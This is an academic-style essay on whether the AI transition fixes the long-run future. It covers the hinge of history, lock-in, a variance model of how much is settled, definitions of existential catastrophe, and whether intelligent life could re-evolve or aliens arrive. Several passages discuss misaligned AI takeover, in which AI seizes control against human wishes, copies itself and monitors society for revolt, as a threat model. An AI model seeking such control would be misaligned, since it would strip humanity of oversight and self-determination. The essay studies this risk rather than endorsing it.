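# Does the AI transition settle the long-run future? Extinction, misaligned takeover and the outcomes in between

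## The argument that the AI transition settles the future either way

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. The case for it starts from the possibility that nearly everyone who will ever live may be still to come. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and civilisation could last far longer if people or their descendants settle other star systems. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put the expected number of future beings at 10^24 or more, allowing for space settlement and conscious artificial minds. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do now.

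However large the far future is, it is a practical concern only if people today can predictably affect it. Most of what anyone does now will have no foreseeable effect in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people can have a lasting influence if the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states and they can change the odds of each. A persistent state is one in which the world, once there, can be expected to remain for an extremely long time. Their clearest example is human extinction, but they also include humanity's continued existence and rule by an artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain. Some longtermists think that the arrival of advanced AI will push the world into a persistent state whatever happens, and that the present is therefore the most important time there has been or will be.

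### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave the idea its name in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." His reason was the growth of technological power. He thought that if humanity acts wisely for a few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk in Oxford in 2015, he added that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may also be the critical period in the history of the universe. MacAskill (2020) collects these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and points out that Parfit made these claims in passing and hardly argued for them. MacAskill then tries to work out what the idea means and whether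 it is true.

MacAskill knows of two views of history that would support this claim. On the time of perils view, named after Carl Sagan's phrase, extinction is unusually likely now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, and it will become much less likely within a few centuries as people learn restraint or spread to other planets. On the value lock-in view, a technology will soon let whoever is in charge keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates this second view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, for whom the technology is greater-than-human AI. On their account, an AI able to improve its own intelligence might overtake humanity within days or weeks and then use the resources of the accessible universe as it liked. Human values would shape everything that followed if people had managed to give them to the AI; otherwise its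 own goals would. "Either way," MacAskill writes, "how this transition goes will determine the entire future of the universe." Bostrom had made a similar point in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that whether humanity succeeds or fails, this is "probably the last challenge we will ever face".

MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), uses a gentler image for it. The book compares society to molten glass, which may set into something beautiful or deformed, or may shatter while still hot. All three outcomes are equally final in this image.

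### The argument in premises

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has in mind systems that automate scientific and technological work. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary of his writing on the subject, explains why such systems might speed everything up. More resources would fund more AI, which would produce more ideas, which would produce more resources. An AI system is misaligned if its aims differ from those its makers or users intended. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, and humans may or may not survive. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, research and decision-making that humans do now.

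Karnofsky also gives perhaps the plainest statement of this argument. In *The Most Important Century* he sees a good chance that technology developed this century will cause humans as we know them to stop being the main force in world events. Whatever takes their place, "perhaps digital people, misaligned AI, or something else", will then build highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. A diagram in his *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* shows transformative AI leading to a world of digital people (conscious minds running as software), a world run by misaligned AI or a world run by something else, and each of these leading to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

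As a series of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Transformative AI is likely to arrive this century.
2. The AI transition will end either in extinction or misaligned takeover, or in success.
3. Extinction and misaligned takeover are permanent.
4. Success is permanent too.
5. So little about the long-run future will stay open after the transition, and the present is pivotal.

Karnofsky's version comes with "a good chance" attached, and it is fairest to read all of these as claims about what is likely.

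Premise 1 is a forecasting question. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay MacAskill wrote for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, cites odds from the forecasting site Metaculus of 77 per cent for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as humans) by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Expected dates change often. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they did a year before, and opinion had shifted back before the video was released. But whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060 does not affect the rest of the argument, so the premises examined here are 2, 3 and 4.

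Premise 2 leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as a takeover attempt that fails, a disaster from which people recover, or a long period of patching and adapting in which nobody wins. Greaves and MacAskill give the usual grounds for premise 3, which are that humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time, and that a ruling superintelligence could copy itself as easily as people copy software, would not age, and could watch every part of society for signs of revolt. Their support for premise 4 is weaker than it may look. They argue that the existence of humanity is a persistent state, since a species with modern technology and a wide geographical spread is hard to kill off. But humanity could continue to exist without doing well or having decided anything. Getting from survival to a settled success requires the further assumption that the winners would use AI to keep their arrangements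 in place, much as a bad ruler would.

### A low prior and a rising trend

MacAskill's 2020 paper argues against the conclusion and mostly leaves the premises alone. He measures the importance of a time by the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He calls this the time's influentialness, and chose it to help decide whether altruists should spend now or save for later. On this measure, the hinge of history hypothesis claims that people alive today are among the very most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live.

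Influence in this sense depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but had very little influence. This distinction matters because the conclusion of the either-way argument is primarily about pivotal times.

On its face, the hypothesis is extremely improbable. MacAskill uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason, before considering the evidence, as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if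 it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent factor is around three. The arguments for lock-in are informal and concern events that have not happened.

MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". Someone whose reasoning puts them at the centre of history should suspect the reasoning, just as someone who deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People have made this mistake before. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill says that anyone who cannot believe the hinge hypothesis has to reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story about AI, because the story entails it.

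His other argument is an extrapolation from past progress. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, thought slavery natural, and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. Such a person would have done better to pass money on to people today than to spend it on good works. Since knowledge and moral understanding should keep growing, people today would probably also do better to pass money on to their successors. This argument has a weak point when applied to AI, because wiser successors can do more good only if something is left for them to decide, and if premise 5 is true there is very little. Using the trend against the either-way argument therefore assumes that the future stays open, which is the point in dispute.

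MacAskill grants that the present is unusual. Civilisation is still on one planet and small enough for a single group to affect all of it. Growth is also far too fast to last. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that influence could quite possibly peak at some point in the next several millennia, but that this gives little reason to think it is peaking now.

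### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to MacAskill's wording of the hypothesis because it assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's wording, people who knew they lived at the hinge would also know that extinction was not coming, and would have no reason to prevent it. His definition therefore excludes extinction, which is half of the bad branch in premise 2.

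The repair Mogensen suggests is to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while fearing that the actual number is small. The prior then changes. Let N be the number of people, in millions, among whom the present generation is to rank itself. If N is some definite number n, the chance of being in the top million is 1/n. Averaging over the possible values gives

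Pr(being in the top million) = Σ (1/n) · Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

The relevant quantity is E(1/N), the expected value of one over the population, rather than 1/E(N), which is one over the expected population. E(1/N) is far larger when small and enormous futures both have a real chance, because small futures contribute most to E(1/N), while E(N) depends mostly on enormous ones. Mogensen gives the example of a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. If the other 90 per cent goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, using 1/E(N) gives a probability near one in a million trillion, thirteen orders of magnitude lower. One in 77,000 is still a low probability, but evidence favouring the hypothesis by a factor of several thousand would raise it to one in ten, and evidence could conceivably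 be that strong.

How far this helps the either-way argument depends on the outcome. Nearly all of that one in 77,000 comes from the case in which nobody lives after the present generation, where it is easy to rank high because there are so few people to be ranked against. Given a long future, the prior is as low as MacAskill made it. A takeover that filled the galaxy with conscious AI systems would also count as a long future, if those systems belong in the group from which one is a random draw. So Mogensen's argument blocks the quick dismissal of Parfit's claim, but it gives no further reason to think that a takeover or a success would be permanent.

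Mogensen objects that a rising trend in influence would make the present the most influential time so far, which is already improbable under the self-sampling assumption. He also doubts that the trend bears on the choice between spending and saving. If the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the growing value of spending is no reason to wait.

### What MacAskill thinks now

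By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind about much of this. In an interview that year with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted an "outside view", which relies on base rates and stable trends, with an "inside view", which looks at how things work underneath. By his informal tally, the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and the progress of AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly, with models doing well on tests of machine-learning research. He considered the next five or ten years special because AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, mostly do not share his views. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes a century of technological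 progress happening in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions following one another quickly.

The tally is a partial answer to the 2020 paper, which relied on how badly people judge the importance of their own time. But anyone could check all of its entries within a few years. They support premise 1 and the expectation of an eventful few decades. Being right about solar power is little evidence that someone can judge whether a regime could last a billion years.

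MacAskill has not fully accepted the premise that the AI transition settles the future either way. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes still differ in value, to fall by only about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Why the bad branch matters

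Suppose that success would last forever but that misaligned rule tended to break down, or that after a catastrophe somebody rebuilt and developed advanced AI again. A bad transition would be horrific for the people who lived through it, but for the long-run future it would only be a delay, because people would face the large choices again, perhaps more than once. If the probability of a bad transition were one half, there would be an even chance that the AI transition settled nothing and that some later period could at least as reasonably be called the hinge. The transition would still matter enormously, but as one important period among several. Its rank would depend on how many more were to come and how well placed people were to meet them.

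The bad outcomes also differ from each other more than premise 3 implies. After extinction, there may be nobody left for whom things could go better or worse. But Forethought notes that an AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a misaligned AI might pursue any of a wide array of goals, some worse than others by human standards. If those goals could still change after the takeover, the value of the future would remain undecided even though humans had permanently lost control.

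## What it means for the long-run future to be settled

Whether the either-way premise is true, and the AI transition leaves little open however it goes, depends on what "open" means. The definitions that people use are about probability. Things can still change in a settled future, since the galaxy-wide civilisations that Karnofsky imagines would presumably change a good deal over billions of years. A settled future can also have physically possible alternatives. If it couldn't, nothing would ever be settled, because even after extinction, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom.

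### Lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful one in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). For them, an important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if:

- before then, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- afterwards, that uncertainty is much smaller, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

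They give human extinction as one example of a lock-in event under this definition. In their other example, many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently out of reach. This counts as lock-in even though nobody has taken control, because nobody can do so afterward.

The definition depends on whose uncertainty counts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use what they call a "pseudo-objective" probability. This is the forecast of an observer who is much better informed than anyone alive and has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. People who know less than the observer have further uncertainty of their own. For example, someone might give a world government a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Whether it lasts is still open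 if the observer would also say 50 per cent, but already settled if the observer would be nearly certain one way or the other and the person can't tell which.

The AI transition can settle the long-run future only if that future is not already determined. It would already be determined, in broad terms, if humanity were almost certain to die out within a million years whatever it did, if evolution always pushed intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or if moral reflection always led it to the same goal. But if the choices of intelligent beings never become predictable, nothing will settle the future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend an intermediate position, that the most important features of the future are undetermined now but could become determined fairly soon. They mostly discuss whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

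They are especially concerned with global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in need not be permanent to count, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. For example, it could end when the civilisation meets aliens after a billion years.

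Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in differently, as making key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". That definition requires deciding whose abilities count, which is awkward if some of the beings in charge were built to dislike change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining lock-in by probability, but they acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess about the ideal society from a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but is unlikely to after so much reflection.

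Other writers on AI use "lock-in" for less lasting things. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses it in the usual social-science sense, for a choice that has become difficult to reverse. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses it for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In its model, people and AI systems learn from one another, and once their mutual trust passes a threshold, the whole group converges on a falsehood. A software standard or a false belief could be locked in for decades in these senses without settling the long-run future.

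### Persistent path-dependence

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows of, but he prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. The effects of an event have this property if they meet three conditions:

- They could easily not have occurred if history had gone another way.
- One can expect them to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
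- They predictably change how valuable one should expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

The last condition excludes many long-lasting effects. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road changes which people are later born, and that this happens to lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The effect might last as long as extinction would, but nobody could have foreseen it, and not helping was just as likely to lead to a dictatorship.

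MacAskill objects to the term "lock-in" because it suggests a trap. The word can lead people to look for what mathematicians call an absorbing state, a condition that is never left once entered. Yet in some of the central cases, rulers keep society as they like it and never change it, though they could whenever they wanted. One could instead call a society locked in if its present state is very likely to persist, but that definition depends on what counts as the same state. A strict reading excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, and a loose one includes cases that nobody would call lock-in.

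His other example is a world in which either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after aligned superintelligence is built. In either case, the system of government might change dramatically over the following ages. Which country won could still make a lasting difference to the expected value of the future, even if no particular arrangement lasted.

There is also no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path-dependence, since uncertainty can be more or less "notable" and can shrink by any amount. An AI transition could easily have some effects that last as long as civilisation does and still leave most of what matters undecided. Someone who defends the either-way premise has to show that little remains undecided, and so needs a way to say how much does.

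### Measuring how much the transition settles

MacAskill gives his own estimate for this century in terms of variance, which we can use to measure how settled the long-run future is. The long-run variance at a given time is the average squared difference between the value the whole future might have and its expected value, given what is known at that time.

Let V be the value of the whole future and T the outcome of the AI transition. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the variance of V in two:

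Var(V) = Var(E[V | T]) + E[Var(V | T)]

Total variance equals the variance between the outcomes of the transition plus the average variance within them. The first part measures how far apart the outcomes are in expected value, and the second measures how much doubt would remain, on average, once the outcome was known. The share that the transition settles is the first part divided by the total.

Suppose that a bad future has a value of 0 and an excellent one a value of 1, and that the transition has only two possible outcomes. It goes badly with a probability of 40 per cent, and the future is then worth exactly 0. Otherwise it goes well, and the future is worth 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected value before the transition is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The between part of the variance is 0.4 × 0.54² + 0.6 × 0.36² = 0.194, and the within part is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. The transition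 therefore settles about 97 per cent of the variance, which fits the either-way premise.

The example can also include an unresolved outcome, meaning a state of the world after the transition in which most of the long-run variance remains. If this outcome has a probability of 50 per cent, the future that follows it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The remaining 50 per cent is split into 20 per cent for bad outcomes and 30 per cent for good ones, which keeps the odds between them the same as before.

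| | Bad or good | Bad, good or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Variance between outcomes | 0.194 | 0.098 |
| Average variance within outcomes | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Total variance | 0.200 | 0.226 |
| Share settled | 97% | 43% |

The expected value barely changes and the total variance rises only a little, but more than half of the variance now remains after the transition. Someone who learned that the transition had ended unresolved would be *less* sure about the value of the future than before, because the variance in that case is 0.25, up from 0.226. This can happen because the law guarantees only that variance falls on average across the outcomes.

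Even a 10 per cent chance of an unresolved outcome lowers the share settled to 85 per cent, if the rest is divided between bad and good in the same proportion. The share also depends on how uncertain the value of an unresolved future would be. These figures assume the most uncertain case, an even chance of 0 or 1. If the value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share in the three-outcome example would be 69 per cent instead of 43.

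### The choice of value scale

Moving the zero point or changing the unit doesn't affect the share, because both parts of the variance scale by the same factor. The share depends on how far apart different futures are in value, and moral views disagree enormously about that.

Forethought's *better futures* series assigns a value of 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor and 1 to a "best feasible" future, one at least as good as the outcome at the 99.99th percentile. It values futures in between by comparing them with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.9 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

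If there is a low ceiling on how good the future can be, a society of a hundred billion people, all happy, free and at peace, might be nearly as good as the best feasible future. Many other futures in which humanity survives would be too, so whether humanity survives would largely settle how good the future is. If value is instead proportional to the resources put to good use, the same society would achieve almost none of the value that is feasible. Forethought estimates that even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of it. On this view, whether the transition led to extinction or to that happy society would make very little difference to how much of the feasible value is achieved.

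The same essays contain a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, because one low factor is enough to ruin a future that does well on the others. If this model replaces the good outcome in the two-outcome example, the difference between failure and success accounts for only 11 per cent of the variance, down from 97. Forethought thinks that most plausible moral views are "fussy" in roughly this way.

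This doesn't by itself refute the either-way premise, because the 11 per cent figure treats every success as the same outcome. If a successful transition also fixed *which* kind of success people would get, much of the variance counted as remaining would be gone by the end of the transition. T should therefore include everything about the world after the transition that the well-informed observer could use to forecast its value. But the fussy views do show that, for the premise to hold, the transition must settle the details of a success as well as make a lasting difference between success and failure.

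The bad outcomes raise a similar problem, because both examples value all of them at 0. If half were worth −1 instead, and the transition did not settle which half, the share in the two-outcome example would fall to 82 per cent.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects a claim, which it calls Dichotomy, that can sound like the either-way premise. Dichotomy holds that almost all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does. It concerns which values the future might have, not when it becomes clear which one it will get. The unresolved outcome in the example above fits Dichotomy because its value will be either 0 or 1, even though the transition has not settled which.

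### Rule, predictability and influence

The AI transition could settle who rules without settling how good the future is. Forethought considers a dictator of a perennially stable global regime, whose society could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good depending on what the dictator wanted. If the dictator's wishes were fixed and an observer could read them, the value of the future would be settled along with the ruler. But MacAskill allows that a dictator might later give up power, or reflect at length and change course, so the range of possible futures could in principle stay open. The value of the future can also shift permanently even though the regime does not last, as in his case of the two hegemons.

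A future can also be predictable without anyone having fixed it. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates two processes that end with values no longer changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent deviations, or competition in a stable universe might make the "fittest" values the most common, with nobody in charge. These processes have different implications for the AI transition. A power that takes over could have held other values, so its victory removes real uncertainty. If competition would lead to the same values however the transition went, those values were predictable all along and the transition settled nothing about them.

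An event can settle the long-run future without anyone having influence over it. Suppose a fair coin toss, which nobody can affect, will decide between an excellent future and a worthless one. MacAskill makes a similar point about the time of perils: if extinction risk were high now but people could do nothing to reduce it, that fact would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

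Low variance doesn't imply low influence either. MacAskill's measure of influence counts the good that someone could do, whether or not they do it. By that measure, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have kept him out of politics, but chose not to, was highly influential. Likewise, an immortal ruler who could improve everything but predictably never will has immense influence, even though the long-run variance is close to zero.

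Whose beliefs one uses also matters here. Mogensen notes that MacAskill says to calculate expected good with present-day beliefs, yet MacAskill argues that people in 1600 had little influence because they knew so little. Mogensen suggests that ignorance need not reduce the good people can do in expectation, even if they know about less of it. The either-way premise avoids this difficulty if it is read as a claim about variance from the well-informed observer's point of view, but it then doesn't imply that anyone alive today can affect the result.

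### Catastrophes that look permanent

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, by extinction or otherwise. Greaves distinguishes two ways to make this precise. Under an ex post definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. An ex ante definition uses *expected* value instead, so it depends on how much the event worsens humanity's prospects.

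Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and seems almost certain to last forever. People living shortly afterwards would be right to call this an existential catastrophe on the ex ante definition, but on the ex post definition they couldn't yet know whether it was one. If the regime collapsed after 30 years and civilisation recovered fully, then by that definition no existential catastrophe would have happened, however terrible those years had been.

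Greaves leans towards a version of the ex ante definition, which she states as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V]),

where E_C[V] is the expected value of the future if C happens, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is a large fraction. C must therefore cost at least a large part of what extinction would cost. She suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks that 50 would also be reasonable.

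Greaves illustrates a problem with the phrase "if C happens" using a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over and AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement keeps up everyone else's hopes. When the public finds out years later, their expectations collapse. Yet the discovery has made nothing worse, and intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what C would *bring about*, rather than what one would infer from learning that C had happened. Variance needs the same care, because people may become much more certain about the future simply by finding out what was settled long before.

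In another of her cases, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, the regime has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had used nearly the same case against Bostrom's definition, which requires a "permanent and drastic" destruction of potential. Such a regime seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it is just the kind of thing one should try to avoid, but it would be very odd to call it one if humanity later escaped and recovered. They proposed the expected-value definition to deal with this. On their account, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and losing the hope of escape later would be another. Escaping would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value.

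So an event can be an existential catastrophe in the ex ante sense and still leave the future open. In the three-outcome example, the expected value before the transition is 0.52 and the variance is 0.226. Suppose that AI takes over and that the future is then worth 1 if humanity fully recovers and 0 if it does not. With a 1 per cent chance of recovery, the takeover removes 98 per cent of the expected value and 96 per cent of the variance, so it is a catastrophe and the future is close to settled. With a 20 per cent chance of recovery, the takeover still removes 62 per cent of the expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe if α is one half, but 71 per cent of the variance remains. The either-way premise requires an AI takeover to be permanent, and this does not follow from its being an existential catastrophe.

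## Is human extinction permanent?

Premise 3 says that extinction and misaligned takeover are permanent. It looks most secure for extinction, because no human would be left to start again. But the either-way premise concerns the whole long-run future, and much of it could go on without humans.

### What has to die out

Greaves starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the extinction of the human species", and rejects it for two reasons. First, humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. Second, the species itself is not what matters. Humans stand out on Earth for their intelligence and sentience, by which she means their capacity for well-being. If their descendants evolved into a new species, or if another species with both traits replaced them,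 that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Her second definition is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

*Homo sapiens* could disappear in several ways, with different consequences for the long-run future. People's descendants might change so much that a biologist would class them as a new species, which would carry on where humans left off. A virus might kill every human but spare other mammals. Intelligent life from Earth would then be gone, but the surviving mammals would have perhaps a billion years in which to produce it again, and if they did, its extinction would have been temporary. If a disaster sterilised the planet, Earth could never again produce anyone to use it or the stars around it. Only a lasting end to all intelligent life from Earth would leave this part of the cosmos empty, and then only if nobody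 arrived from elsewhere.

Greaves sets unrelated aliens aside, since their existence elsewhere does not reduce the loss. That seems right for aliens who stay where they are, but aliens who would move into space humans might have used are different, because what they do there depends on whether humanity survives.

### Two ways to fill the gap

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species will develop high intelligence, cumulative culture and technology while the Earth is still habitable. If none does, or if all life on Earth is gone, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our region of space at around 50 per cent. If he is right, preventing human extinction would mainly affect who occupies the region, and to a lesser extent whether anyone does.

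Suppose that after human extinction, another species on Earth builds a civilisation with probability r and, if none does, aliens come with probability a. The region stays empty with probability (1 − r)(1 − a), which is 25 per cent if r and a are both 50 per cent. If a replacement would be exactly as good as human civilisation, extinction loses the value of the future only in that 25 per cent of cases. Preventing extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than if nothing could replace humanity, which is the figure MacAskill gives.

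If a replacement is worth q times as much as human civilisation, preventing extinction keeps this share of the value it would have without replacements:

1 − q × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)]

With both chances at 50 per cent and replacements half as good as humans, the share is about 63 per cent. If the replacements were more than a third better than humans, the share would be negative, meaning that preventing extinction would make the long-run future worse.

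### Could another species do it again?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve. Humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear, and he saw no reason why evolution and the burning of a star should run on similar timescales. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would on average take much longer than the time available. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a version in which primitive life starts easily but intelligent life is very rare, even where conditions are favourable.

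Most of these steps would not need repeating. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Other mammals are already past the first four. Carter's argument therefore counts against MacAskill's estimate only if the step from other animals to humans was hard. However, everyone whose list Mills and colleagues surveyed thought it was.

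Suppose that the last step takes m billion years on average, that it is equally likely to happen at any moment, and that the Earth has one billion habitable years left. The chance that it happens again in that time is 1 − e^(−1/m), which exceeds 50 per cent only if m is below about 1.4. If m were 5.6, roughly the Earth's whole habitable lifetime in billions of years, the chance would be 16 per cent, and if m were ten times that, it would be under 2 per cent. MacAskill's estimate therefore more or less requires the last step not to be hard.

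We also can't infer how difficult the step is from how long it took last time. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that, in Carter's model, hard steps that finish before the deadline take about the same time on average, however difficult they are. If both finished before the deadline, a step expected to take a trillion years would typically take about as long as one expected to take ten billion.

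Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A trait that seems to have evolved only once may have evolved at other times without leaving a trace, or the first species to acquire it may have stopped others from evolving it. They suggest that human-like intelligence might have arisen more than once among early humans and their relatives, with *Homo sapiens* then driving the others to extinction. They also note that crows and octopuses use tools. They attribute humans' late arrival to the late rise of oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and open fires need nearly 90 per cent of it. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history.

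If Mills and colleagues are right, the prospects for a successor look much better. The air is already suitable, and human extinction would remove the species that occupies the niche. Earth's rate of one technological species in 400 million years is worthless as evidence, though, because only a planet where such a species had evolved could have anyone on it to calculate the rate. Taken at face value, it would imply a chance above 90 per cent of another within the next billion years. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified Carter's model, and their argument is about how humans arose, not what would follow them. They propose a test using other planets. If there are no hard steps, signs of life should be common on Earth-like planets, and signs of technology should be common on the older ones. Until astronomers can check, "more than 50 per cent" is a reasonable guess if one accepts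 the critics' picture, but much too high if one accepts Carter's.

### Would aliens come?

MacAskill cites two papers for his estimate about aliens, one of them by Hanson and colleagues. They model civilisations that expand in all directions at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. The model is meant to explain why humans are so early. Small stars can last thousands of times longer than the Sun, so if there were several hard steps, most advanced life should appear in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of it would come after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable beyond 50 billion years. Their explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it still empty must have come early.

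They estimate that such civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, where civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With faster expansion and more hard steps, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Aliens might therefore arrive before another species on Earth could take humanity's place.

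In this model, the expanding civilisations eventually fill all of space, so a would be close to 1. MacAskill's 50 per cent must include a lot of doubt about the model, and I think that doubt is deserved. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps as an input, and wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since published one. Without hard steps, humans no longer look so early, and the main reason for believing in these aliens is much weaker. The two halves of MacAskill's estimate are therefore in tension, since another species is more likely to evolve technology if the last step was easy, while this case for aliens requires several hard steps.

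The other paper is by Olson (2020), *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. It relies on the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which observers in exactly one's own situation are more likely to exist. This favours a universe in which civilisations are common, but not so common that one of them would already have overrun the galaxy. Olson derives the share of the universe that expanding life can be expected never to reach, given that a search of the whole sky finds no such civilisation:

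S₀ / (S₀ + S∞ × v³)

Here v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. S₀, about 1,270, measures the opportunities that civilisations have had so far to arise and reach a given place, and S∞, about 208,000, measures the opportunities they will ever have. At half the speed of light the share is about 5 per cent, and at a fifth it is 43 per cent. Olson thinks the self-indication assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

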